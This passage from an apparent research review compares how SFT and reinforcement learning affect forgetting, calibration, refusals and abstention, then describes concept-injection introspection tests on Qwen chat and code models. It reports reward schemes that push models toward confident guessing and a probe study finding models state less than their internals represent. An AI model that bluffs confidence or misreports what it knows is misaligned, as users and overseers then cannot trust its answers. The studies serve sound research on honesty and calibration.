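$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to an output $y$ after a prompt $x$. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to outputs that were likely under the original. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.283 for SFT without thinking and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. On MATH500, it was 0.372 and 0.084, respectively.

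They also projected each layer's activations onto the two directions of greatest variation, averaged the positions over all layers, and measured how far the average had moved.

| Training | Shift on math | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

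Reinforcement learning always moved the representations least, but the size of the shift does not predict the drop in performance well. On the non-reasoning tasks, SFT with thinking moved the representations about as far as reinforcement learning did, yet scored 32 points lower. SFT without thinking moved them three times as far as SFT with thinking and scored higher than it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the drift account more thoroughly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tracked its average score on six unrelated benchmarks. Because a badly chosen learning rate could make either method look bad, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. GRPO left the unrelated scores almost unchanged as the new skill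 improved. SFT lowered them, most sharply in math, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

The researchers built a toy version because finding the cause with language models would have taken too much compute. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network could label an even digit with any even number and an odd digit with any odd number, so many different patterns of answers were equally correct. The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect prediction). The same curve fitted both training methods. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in activations, at 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models,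 KL divergence predicted forgetting with a lower $R^2$ of 0.71.

This supports what the drift account says about outputs. It supports what the account says about representations much more weakly, although Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT disturbed the model's representations of Wikipedia text more than reinforcement learning did.

One argument is that reinforcement learning drifts less because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own current outputs. Suppose a model gives a short correct solution with probability 0.3, a long correct one with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. If training only filters out wrong answers, the correct solutions keep their proportions and end up at 0.75 and 0.25. The new model's divergence from the old, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is then $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92. If the model instead learns from a teacher that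 always uses the long solution, it ends up giving that solution with probability 1, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30. This is about two and a half times as large, although both trained models always answer correctly.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the original model. Neural networks do not strictly meet these assumptions. The proof also uses the direction of divergence in the example, but the opposite direction was a slightly better predictor in the toy experiment ($R^2$ of 0.96 versus 0.93).

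Two further experiments support the explanation. Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, trains on the model's own outputs and penalises wrong answers, so the researchers compared four methods covering every combination of these features. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, and the two that used outside data caused more. In the toy task, the researchers also ran SFT on the correct labels closest to what the original network would have produced, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore comes from training on solutions that the model would rarely have written, such as a larger model's long reasoning traces, rather than from SFT itself.

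### Losses after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on math can also make a model worse at other tasks. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on about 50,000 math problems. The models improved on math tests at every level from grade-school problems to AIME, but gained little in programming and science. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on math may interfere with other kinds of reasoning.

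The result comes from one logic test with 200 puzzles, so a single run has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, though each configuration was run three times. Training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, so if drift caused the decline, the penalty was too weak to prevent it. The result is compatible with *RL's Razor*, because an average over six benchmarks can stay level while a particular skill gets worse.

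Huan and colleagues found similar losses in their audit. Reinforcement learning made DAPO-Qwen-32B far better at math, but its scores fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval. SimpleRL-14B's planning score doubled, but its score on graduate-level science dropped ten points. Reinforcement learning usually preserves more general ability than SFT, but there are clear exceptions.

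### Longer supervised training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the SFT losses come partly from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math problems, again with correct solutions from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. One epoch, or pass through the data, took 80 steps. They first trained for one epoch, close to the 1.5 that Huan and colleagues used, and then for eight.

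| Test | Base | One-epoch run | Eight-epoch run at step 20 | Eight-epoch run at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 68.2 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 44.3 | 24.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 42.2 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| GPQA | 41.8 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 69.3 | 40.8 | 74.2 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 54.3 | 35.6 | 68.4 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 72.8 |
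| TruthfulQA (helpfulness) | 94.4 | 79.3 | 49.8 | 96.0 |

The one-epoch run partly reproduces the earlier pattern. Math improved greatly, science and programming improved a little, and instruction following and helpfulness fell. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, IFEval fell to 40.5, close to the 42.3 that Huan and colleagues found. HaluEval scores rose by 21 points in this study but fell by 33 in Huan and colleagues' study, although both used the same base model and the same model to write the solutions. This suggests that differences in how each team ran or scored the test explain much of the collapse that Huan and colleagues found.

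In the eight-epoch run, almost every score dropped sharply within the first 20 steps, then recovered and passed the base model's. These scores are averages over three random seeds, and most of the final gains are larger than the differences between seeds. The pattern also appeared with solutions from another large model, DeepSeek-R1, and in models from other families, though less clearly in some.

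Response length helps explain the dip. On IFEval, the average response grew from about 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, so many responses probably never reached an answer. By the end, the average had fallen back to 3,800. Ren and colleagues infer that the model first picks up the length of the traces and only later learns to use their checking and backtracking productively, so an evaluation after one epoch tests the model partway through this process.

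The number of training steps only partly explains the recovery. With 640 steps in each case, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9 on GPQA and 63.4 on IFEval, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8 and 59.8. Repetition seems to matter for learning such long solutions. Too much training (16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate) still lowered scores broadly, including in math.

These results complicate the drift account. If distance from the original model determined the damage, eight epochs of SFT should normally do more harm than one. But Ren and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, and the model may have been at its most abnormal at step 20. They also began with a base model, which still had much to gain, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured what an instruction-tuned model lost. Drift may predict forgetting well without predicting much about what a model gains at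 the same time.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five math and reasoning tests, and results on the other tests were mixed. But their GRPO model scored only 19.7 on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' scored 55.7 from the same base model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how SFT compares with a well-tuned reinforcement-learning run.

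Longer training had a cost as well: safety worsened as reasoning improved.

### The quality and form of the solutions

Ren and colleagues then kept the eight-epoch schedule and tested four changes to the training data. The first removed the long exploration from each solution and kept only the final write-up. The second used the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection in which many solutions are short or skip steps. The third replaced the math problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, and the fourth used code.

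| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Math, long traces | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| Math, final write-up only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Math, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
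| Code, long traces | 95.7 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

Training on the NuminaMath solutions lowered every score in the table, even in math, and nearly halved the programming score. The other math runs used the same problems, so the subject cannot be the cause. A study that trained only on such data could easily conclude that math fine-tuning damages general ability.

Training on the final write-ups improved reasoning much less than training on the long traces did, but led to slightly better instruction following. It also caused almost no dip in instruction following, with IFEval at 61.6 or above at every checkpoint that Ren and colleagues report. This conflicts with Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT without thinking cut IFEval to 41.4. The results may differ because one team trimmed its short solutions from longer traces while the other had the larger model write them directly,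 or because the two teams ran the test differently.

The most surprising gains came from Countdown, a game that involves no geometry, algebra or science. Training on long Countdown traces nearly tripled the model's AIME score and raised its GPQA score by 11 points. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures, such as trying an option, checking it and going back. Qwen3 may also have already had these procedures from pretraining and learned from the traces to use them more often. The paper's results with InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with a weaker base in math, suggest that prior ability matters. Countdown training raised that model's MATH500 score by less than a point and cut its IFEval score by more than 11 points.

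### Model size

The gains also depended on the model. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same long math traces for eight epochs each. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | −2.7 | −2.1 | −4.9 | +11.7 | −1.3 |
| 4B | +15.4 | +3.8 | +23.3 | +29.3 | −1.5 |
| 8B | +13.3 | +1.9 | +11.0 | +14.3 | +1.8 |
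| 14B | +17.3 | +17.6 | +21.5 | +12.6 | +4.7 |

The smallest model got slightly worse even at math. Its answers to GPQA questions still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, and in one example it repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the length limit. It seems to have learned to imitate long reasoning without learning to reach a conclusion. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by almost 12 points, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

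Among the larger models, the gains do not rise steadily with size. The 4B model improved most on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, partly because it started so low. Its initial score on GPQA, a four-option test, was 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The 14B model has its clearest advantage in programming. In Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT experiments on chemistry, by contrast, size did not help, and instruction-tuned models of 3B, 7B and 14B all faced the same trade-off between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones.

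### Code traces in place of math traces

Ren and colleagues ran a nearly controlled comparison of code and math training, which comparisons of released code and math models don't provide. They trained the same base model on 20,480 long traces about either code or math, with the same schedule and number of updates. However, QwQ-32B wrote the code traces and a different model wrote the math traces, so the subject was not the only difference. They also ran the code version only once.

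Each version did best in its own subject. The code version led by about 12 points on LiveCodeBench, and the math version led by about 6 on AIME. They finished within a point of each other on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The main exception was IFEval, where the code version finished 5 points higher, a gap larger than the variation between seeds in the math runs. Their training curves were also similar, with an early dip, a surge in response length and then a recovery.

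For this model and these tests, replacing code with math mattered much less than replacing good solutions with poor ones. When comparing a code model with a math model, it is therefore easy to mistake an effect of the training data's quality or form for an effect of its subject.

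## Math training, confidence and declining to answer

Most tests of general ability score only whether an answer is right, so declining to answer scores no better than making something up. Reinforcement learning on math problems usually rewards answers the same way. This could make a model more likely to guess, or more confident when it is wrong, even as its test scores improve.

### Why rewarding only correct answers favours guessing

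Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, guessing on 100 questions with a 5% chance each earns about 5 points instead of 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

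GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in most of these studies, turns this into a change in behaviour. It gives each attempt $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem: one correct guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The correct guess gets an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, whether they are wrong or honest. On average, guesses get +0.38 and abstentions −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and a wrong answer costs nothing.

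One remedy is to penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which is a slip). A guess with a 60% chance would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. They propose this for benchmarks, because nine of the ten popular ones they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong.

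Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward accurate confidence. This requires a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward in a method they call RLCR. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

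$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average correctness reward | Average Brier penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.27 |

The usual reward would be 0.30 in every row, so bluffing would carry no penalty. With the Brier penalty, the best policy is to state 0.3. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states $p$ as its confidence, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Because $p^2$ is above zero, this reward still favours a guess with honestly stated confidence over "I don't know". Someone else can then discard guesses below a chosen confidence threshold.

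Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, more than the roughly −0.31 for the honest 30% answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

### Refusals after training on math problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether ordinary training has the expected effect. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on 40,007 competition-style math problems, all of which had answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

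They then asked each model 600 math word problems and 1,032 factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Before training, the models' average refusal rates across the tests were between 0 and 20%. After training, they hardly refused at all. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less.

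The team also trained with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded only refusals on those. OpenAI's o3-mini made the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number the solver needs. The table shows refusal rates after each kind of training.

| Model | Math, ordinary training | Math, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
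|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

A small change to the math data greatly changed how the three larger models responded to factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their evidence is incomplete, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were in math. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many that it could answer.

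Accuracy did fall on the math tests, by up to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a harder set of 40 competition problems. The reward may explain part of this. A model that cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones gets an average reward of 0.1 for refusing and $0.9p$ for answering, where $p$ is its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. It therefore does better to refuse when $p$ is below 11%. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

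Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only math-specialised model, barely recovered when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. It is also the smallest model, so either its specialisation or its size could explain the result. With 30% unanswerable problems, its average refusal rate reached about 90% with no loss of accuracy on answerable ones, so it was able to learn to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen refusals that a model produces, and at 10% this model may have produced too few.

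### Confidence in math and elsewhere

Overconfidence can also be measured without counting refusals. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence directly while training Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, with GRPO on the same collection of math problems. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got 57.5% of the answers wrong. Even if its confidence in every correct answer was 1, its confidence in the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.965.

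The effect on calibration is less clear. The table gives averages over five math tests, for both token probabilities and stated confidence. PCE is a version of ECE meant to capture only overconfidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
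| Token probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. PCE got worse for token probabilities but better for stated confidence. The PCE figures are doubtful, because two rows show PCE above ECE, which is impossible by the paper's formula. The most consistent change is the fall in AUROC, which means confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. After training, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

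A model earns the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, but it earns just as much by dividing its probability between two correct solutions. The reward therefore allows a model to collapse onto one response but does not require it. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows necessarily from the reward because they treat the single-response policy as the best one, when it is only one of many best policies.

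Training the model on programming problems instead gave similar results. On LiveCodeBench, ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.393 and PCE rose from 0.478 to 0.522. These results don't suggest that code and math training differ in this respect.

For users who ask about subjects other than math, the effect on those subjects matters more. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math, and separately on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math. Both teams rewarded only correct answers in these runs and then asked the models to state their confidence.

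| Study | Training subject | ECE in that subject | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Math | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Math | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |

In all three cases, calibration improved in the training subject and got worse elsewhere. An evaluation on math alone would have missed the decline. In the first study, math training raised accuracy on the other subjects from 47.8% to 52.5%, so the worse calibration there doesn't simply reflect lost ability, and confidence must have risen more than accuracy.

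The HotpotQA result is the best evidence on whether math itself harms calibration. Training on HotpotQA's factual questions harmed calibration outside the training domain at least as much as training on math did. The two runs used different test sets to measure this harm, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, but the reward is a more likely shared cause than the subject.

### Reasoning models that seem both better and worse calibrated

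Comparisons between released chat and reasoning models give contradictory results. Tu and colleagues tested three such pairs on factual questions. In the table, the reasoning model in both Qwen pairs is a version trained by SFT on reasoning traces. The DeepSeek pair compares V3 with R1, which had large-scale reinforcement learning. Accuracy and ECE cover only the questions that every model compared at a given size attempted.

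| Pair | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 → 102 | 12.5% → 10.5% | 0.598 → 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 → 76 | 17.4% → 17.5% | 0.591 → 0.640 |
| DeepSeek | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.496 → 0.317 |

All three reasoning versions attempted far more questions. Calibration got worse in the Qwen pairs and much better in the DeepSeek pair. Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the worse calibration in the Qwen pairs, because the versions trained with it had slightly lower expected calibration error (0.684 at 14B and 0.600 at 32B) than the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning. At 32B, the error was almost the same as the chat model's.

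Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32B parameters with their chat counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count calls for some caution because the paper lists identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. Even without those two, the findings conflict with those of Tu and colleagues. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning version had the lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.042 versus 0.129) and on a harder set of factual questions (0.195 versus 0.297).

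The difficulty of the questions explains why the calibration errors are so much larger in Tu and colleagues' test, but not why the order of the two models reverses. The reasoning model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This did little harm on TriviaQA, where it was right 73% of the time. But at the 17.5% accuracy in Tu and colleagues' test, a model that never states a confidence below 55% must have an ECE of at least 0.375.

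The reversal may come from the skipped questions. In Tu and colleagues' test, the 32B chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, and none of them count towards either model's ECE. The chat model is therefore scored only on the questions it was most likely to answer, which probably makes its calibration look better. The reasoning model's wrong answers to the skipped questions are also left out. Yoon and colleagues instead made sure that every response contained an answer and a confidence, so the chat model had to answer even questions it might otherwise have skipped.

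The teams also asked models for their confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues asked models to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then to choose one of ten ranges with labels such as "Almost certain". They had to force some reasoning models to reason about their confidence, but leaving out that step changed the results only slightly. No study has varied difficulty, skipping and prompting one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

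The form of the reasoning about the question itself did matter. When Yoon and colleagues removed the detours and second thoughts from R1-Distill's reasoning, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Showing chat models three examples of slower reasoning improved their calibration without any training. For GLM-4-32B, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

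Two opposing effects may help reconcile these findings. Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident, while the long reasoning of many reasoning models gives them a chance to notice problems and lower their confidence. The experiments of Ma and colleagues and of Damani and colleagues mostly show the first effect, because their models answered without much exploration. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model averaged only 92 tokens per answer. Yoon and colleagues' comparison includes both effects, and the second was stronger in their tests.

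### Training a model to state its confidence

RLCR improves calibration much more than a better prompt does. Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.10 in math, compared with 0.37 and 0.26 for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point. When the HotpotQA-trained models were tested on other subjects, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered that 0.46 to 0.39.

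RLCR seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, though Ma and colleagues object that it trades accuracy for calibration. They argue that if a model is overconfident, a training step that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and ordinary GRPO 40.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. Across all five tests, RLCR scored 56.5% and GRPO 57.4% when both models had to state their confidence. Wang and colleagues, who also trained models with both methods, found RLCR slightly more accurate.

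Their alternative, DCPO, separates the two aims. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The correctness reward changes only the first part, and a calibration reward changes only the second. The target for the stated confidence is

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{share of the group that is correct}) + (1-\lambda) \cdot z$$

where $z$ is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight attempts are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the signal steadier than a single right-or-wrong outcome.

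DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 on the five math tests, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. A weakness of DCPO is that its reward penalises the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance, and absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule when targets vary. In the example, a model that could not tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by stating a confidence of 0.875 every time, although its true chance of being right is 0.75.

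Outside math, both methods produce much lower calibration error than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the error is still large. In Wang and colleagues' tests on eight other datasets, math-trained models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 with RLCR and 0.32 with DCPO, compared with 0.52 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the model's habits before training. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning only learns from values that the model tries. If a model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure to state it more often is

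$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for that value and $J$ is the average over all values. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.3. When it states 0.3 half the time, the pressure towards 0.3 is about 0.106. When it does so only 1% of the time, the pressure is about 0.004, or one twenty-fifth as strong, although the better choice is the same.

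As a result, stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training still improved how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC on math tests from 0.72 to 0.82.

To address this, they add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then balance the examples so that low, middling and high targets appear equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. With this step, ECE outside math fell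 to 0.18 for RLCR and 0.17 for DCPO, and accuracy was slightly higher.

Even a model trained this way may not report everything it represents about its own answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) repeated the DCPO recipe on Qwen3-8B. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to predict whether the model's answer to a math problem was correct. On harder competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best measure based on the model's output. The gap was wider in the original Qwen3-8B (0.894 versus 0.752), so DCPO narrowed it but didn't close it. However, after a statistical adjustment, the DCPO model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

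### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward abstention directly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns $b$, guessing is better only when the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $b$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied such a reward to math problems. Moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

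*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and rewarded an expression of uncertainty as much as a correct short answer. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But it gave fewer correct answers overall, and was right on about 18% of all PopQA questions, including those it skipped. In principle, this reward favours abstaining whenever the model is less than certain, so the value of $b$ matters, though the trained model was still far from abstaining that often.

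## A chat-tuned and a code-tuned model asked about injected concepts

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against whether its answers are right, but they usually have nothing to check its reports about its internal state against. Models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so they can write similar descriptions whether or not anything inside them corresponds. Concept injection makes a check possible because the experimenter puts a known concept into the model's activations and then asks the model about it. ostegm and bamdad both used this method to compare Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The code model did better in both studies, by at least 38 points in one and about 2 points in the other.

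### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method in tests of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations at one layer just before the response, and subtracted the average activations for other words:

$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}$$

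Here $h_c$ stands for the activations on word $c$ and $\bar{h}$ for the average. The experimenter then starts a new conversation and adds the vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

An injection with a low strength $\alpha$ has no visible effect, and a very high $\alpha$ makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense.

The prompt says that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers.

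The answer can show detection, where the model reports an injected thought, and naming, where it gives the right concept. Lindsey counted a success only when the model did both, in that order. The order matters because a model that has already begun writing about oceans could infer from its own words that someone had injected "ocean", without access to its internal state.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released Claude models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Random vectors had an effect only when they were much larger, and even then in 9 of 100 trials.

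These controls support the model's claim that it detected an injected concept and its naming of that concept, but nothing else in its answer. Lindsey warns that a model may be making up the details when it describes an injected thought as intense or intrusive. Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state before reporting it, and the experiments provide only indirect evidence of that.

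### A large lead for the code model

ostegm ran 24,600 trials on six sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat model, with four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean) and several layers and strengths. The main measure is net detection, which is the pass rate on trials with an injection minus the failure rate on trials without one. ostegm then tested the 32B code model in the same way.

| Model | Passes with injection | Failures without injection | Net detection | Refusals |
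|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 32B, all trials | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8% | 43.9% |
| Chat 32B, refusals excluded | 20.8% | 0.8% | +20.0% | none |
| Code 32B | 59.7% | 1.2% | +58.5% | 0.0% |

ostegm's tables label the chat model "32B-Base", but it is the instruction-tuned version. The study did not include the base model from which both descend.

The −48.8% figure comes mostly from a scoring rule. The judge counted every refusal as a failure, even on trials without an injection, where a model that answers "As an AI, I don't experience thoughts" has not falsely claimed to detect anything. Counting refusals on those trials as correct would cut the false-positive rate to about 0.3% and raise net detection to about +15.6%.

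The chat model refused less often when injections were stronger. It refused on 58.4% of injected trials at a strength of 1.5, 23.1% at 3, 2.2% at 5 and none at 8. Without an injection, it refused about 65% of the time. ostegm suggests that the concept vector overrides a trained refusal, but a strong push in a random direction might do the same, and the study reports no control for this. The chat model's +20.0% is also harder to compare with the code model's +58.5%, because excluding refusals removes mostly weak injections from the chat model's results, while the code model's results include injections of every strength.

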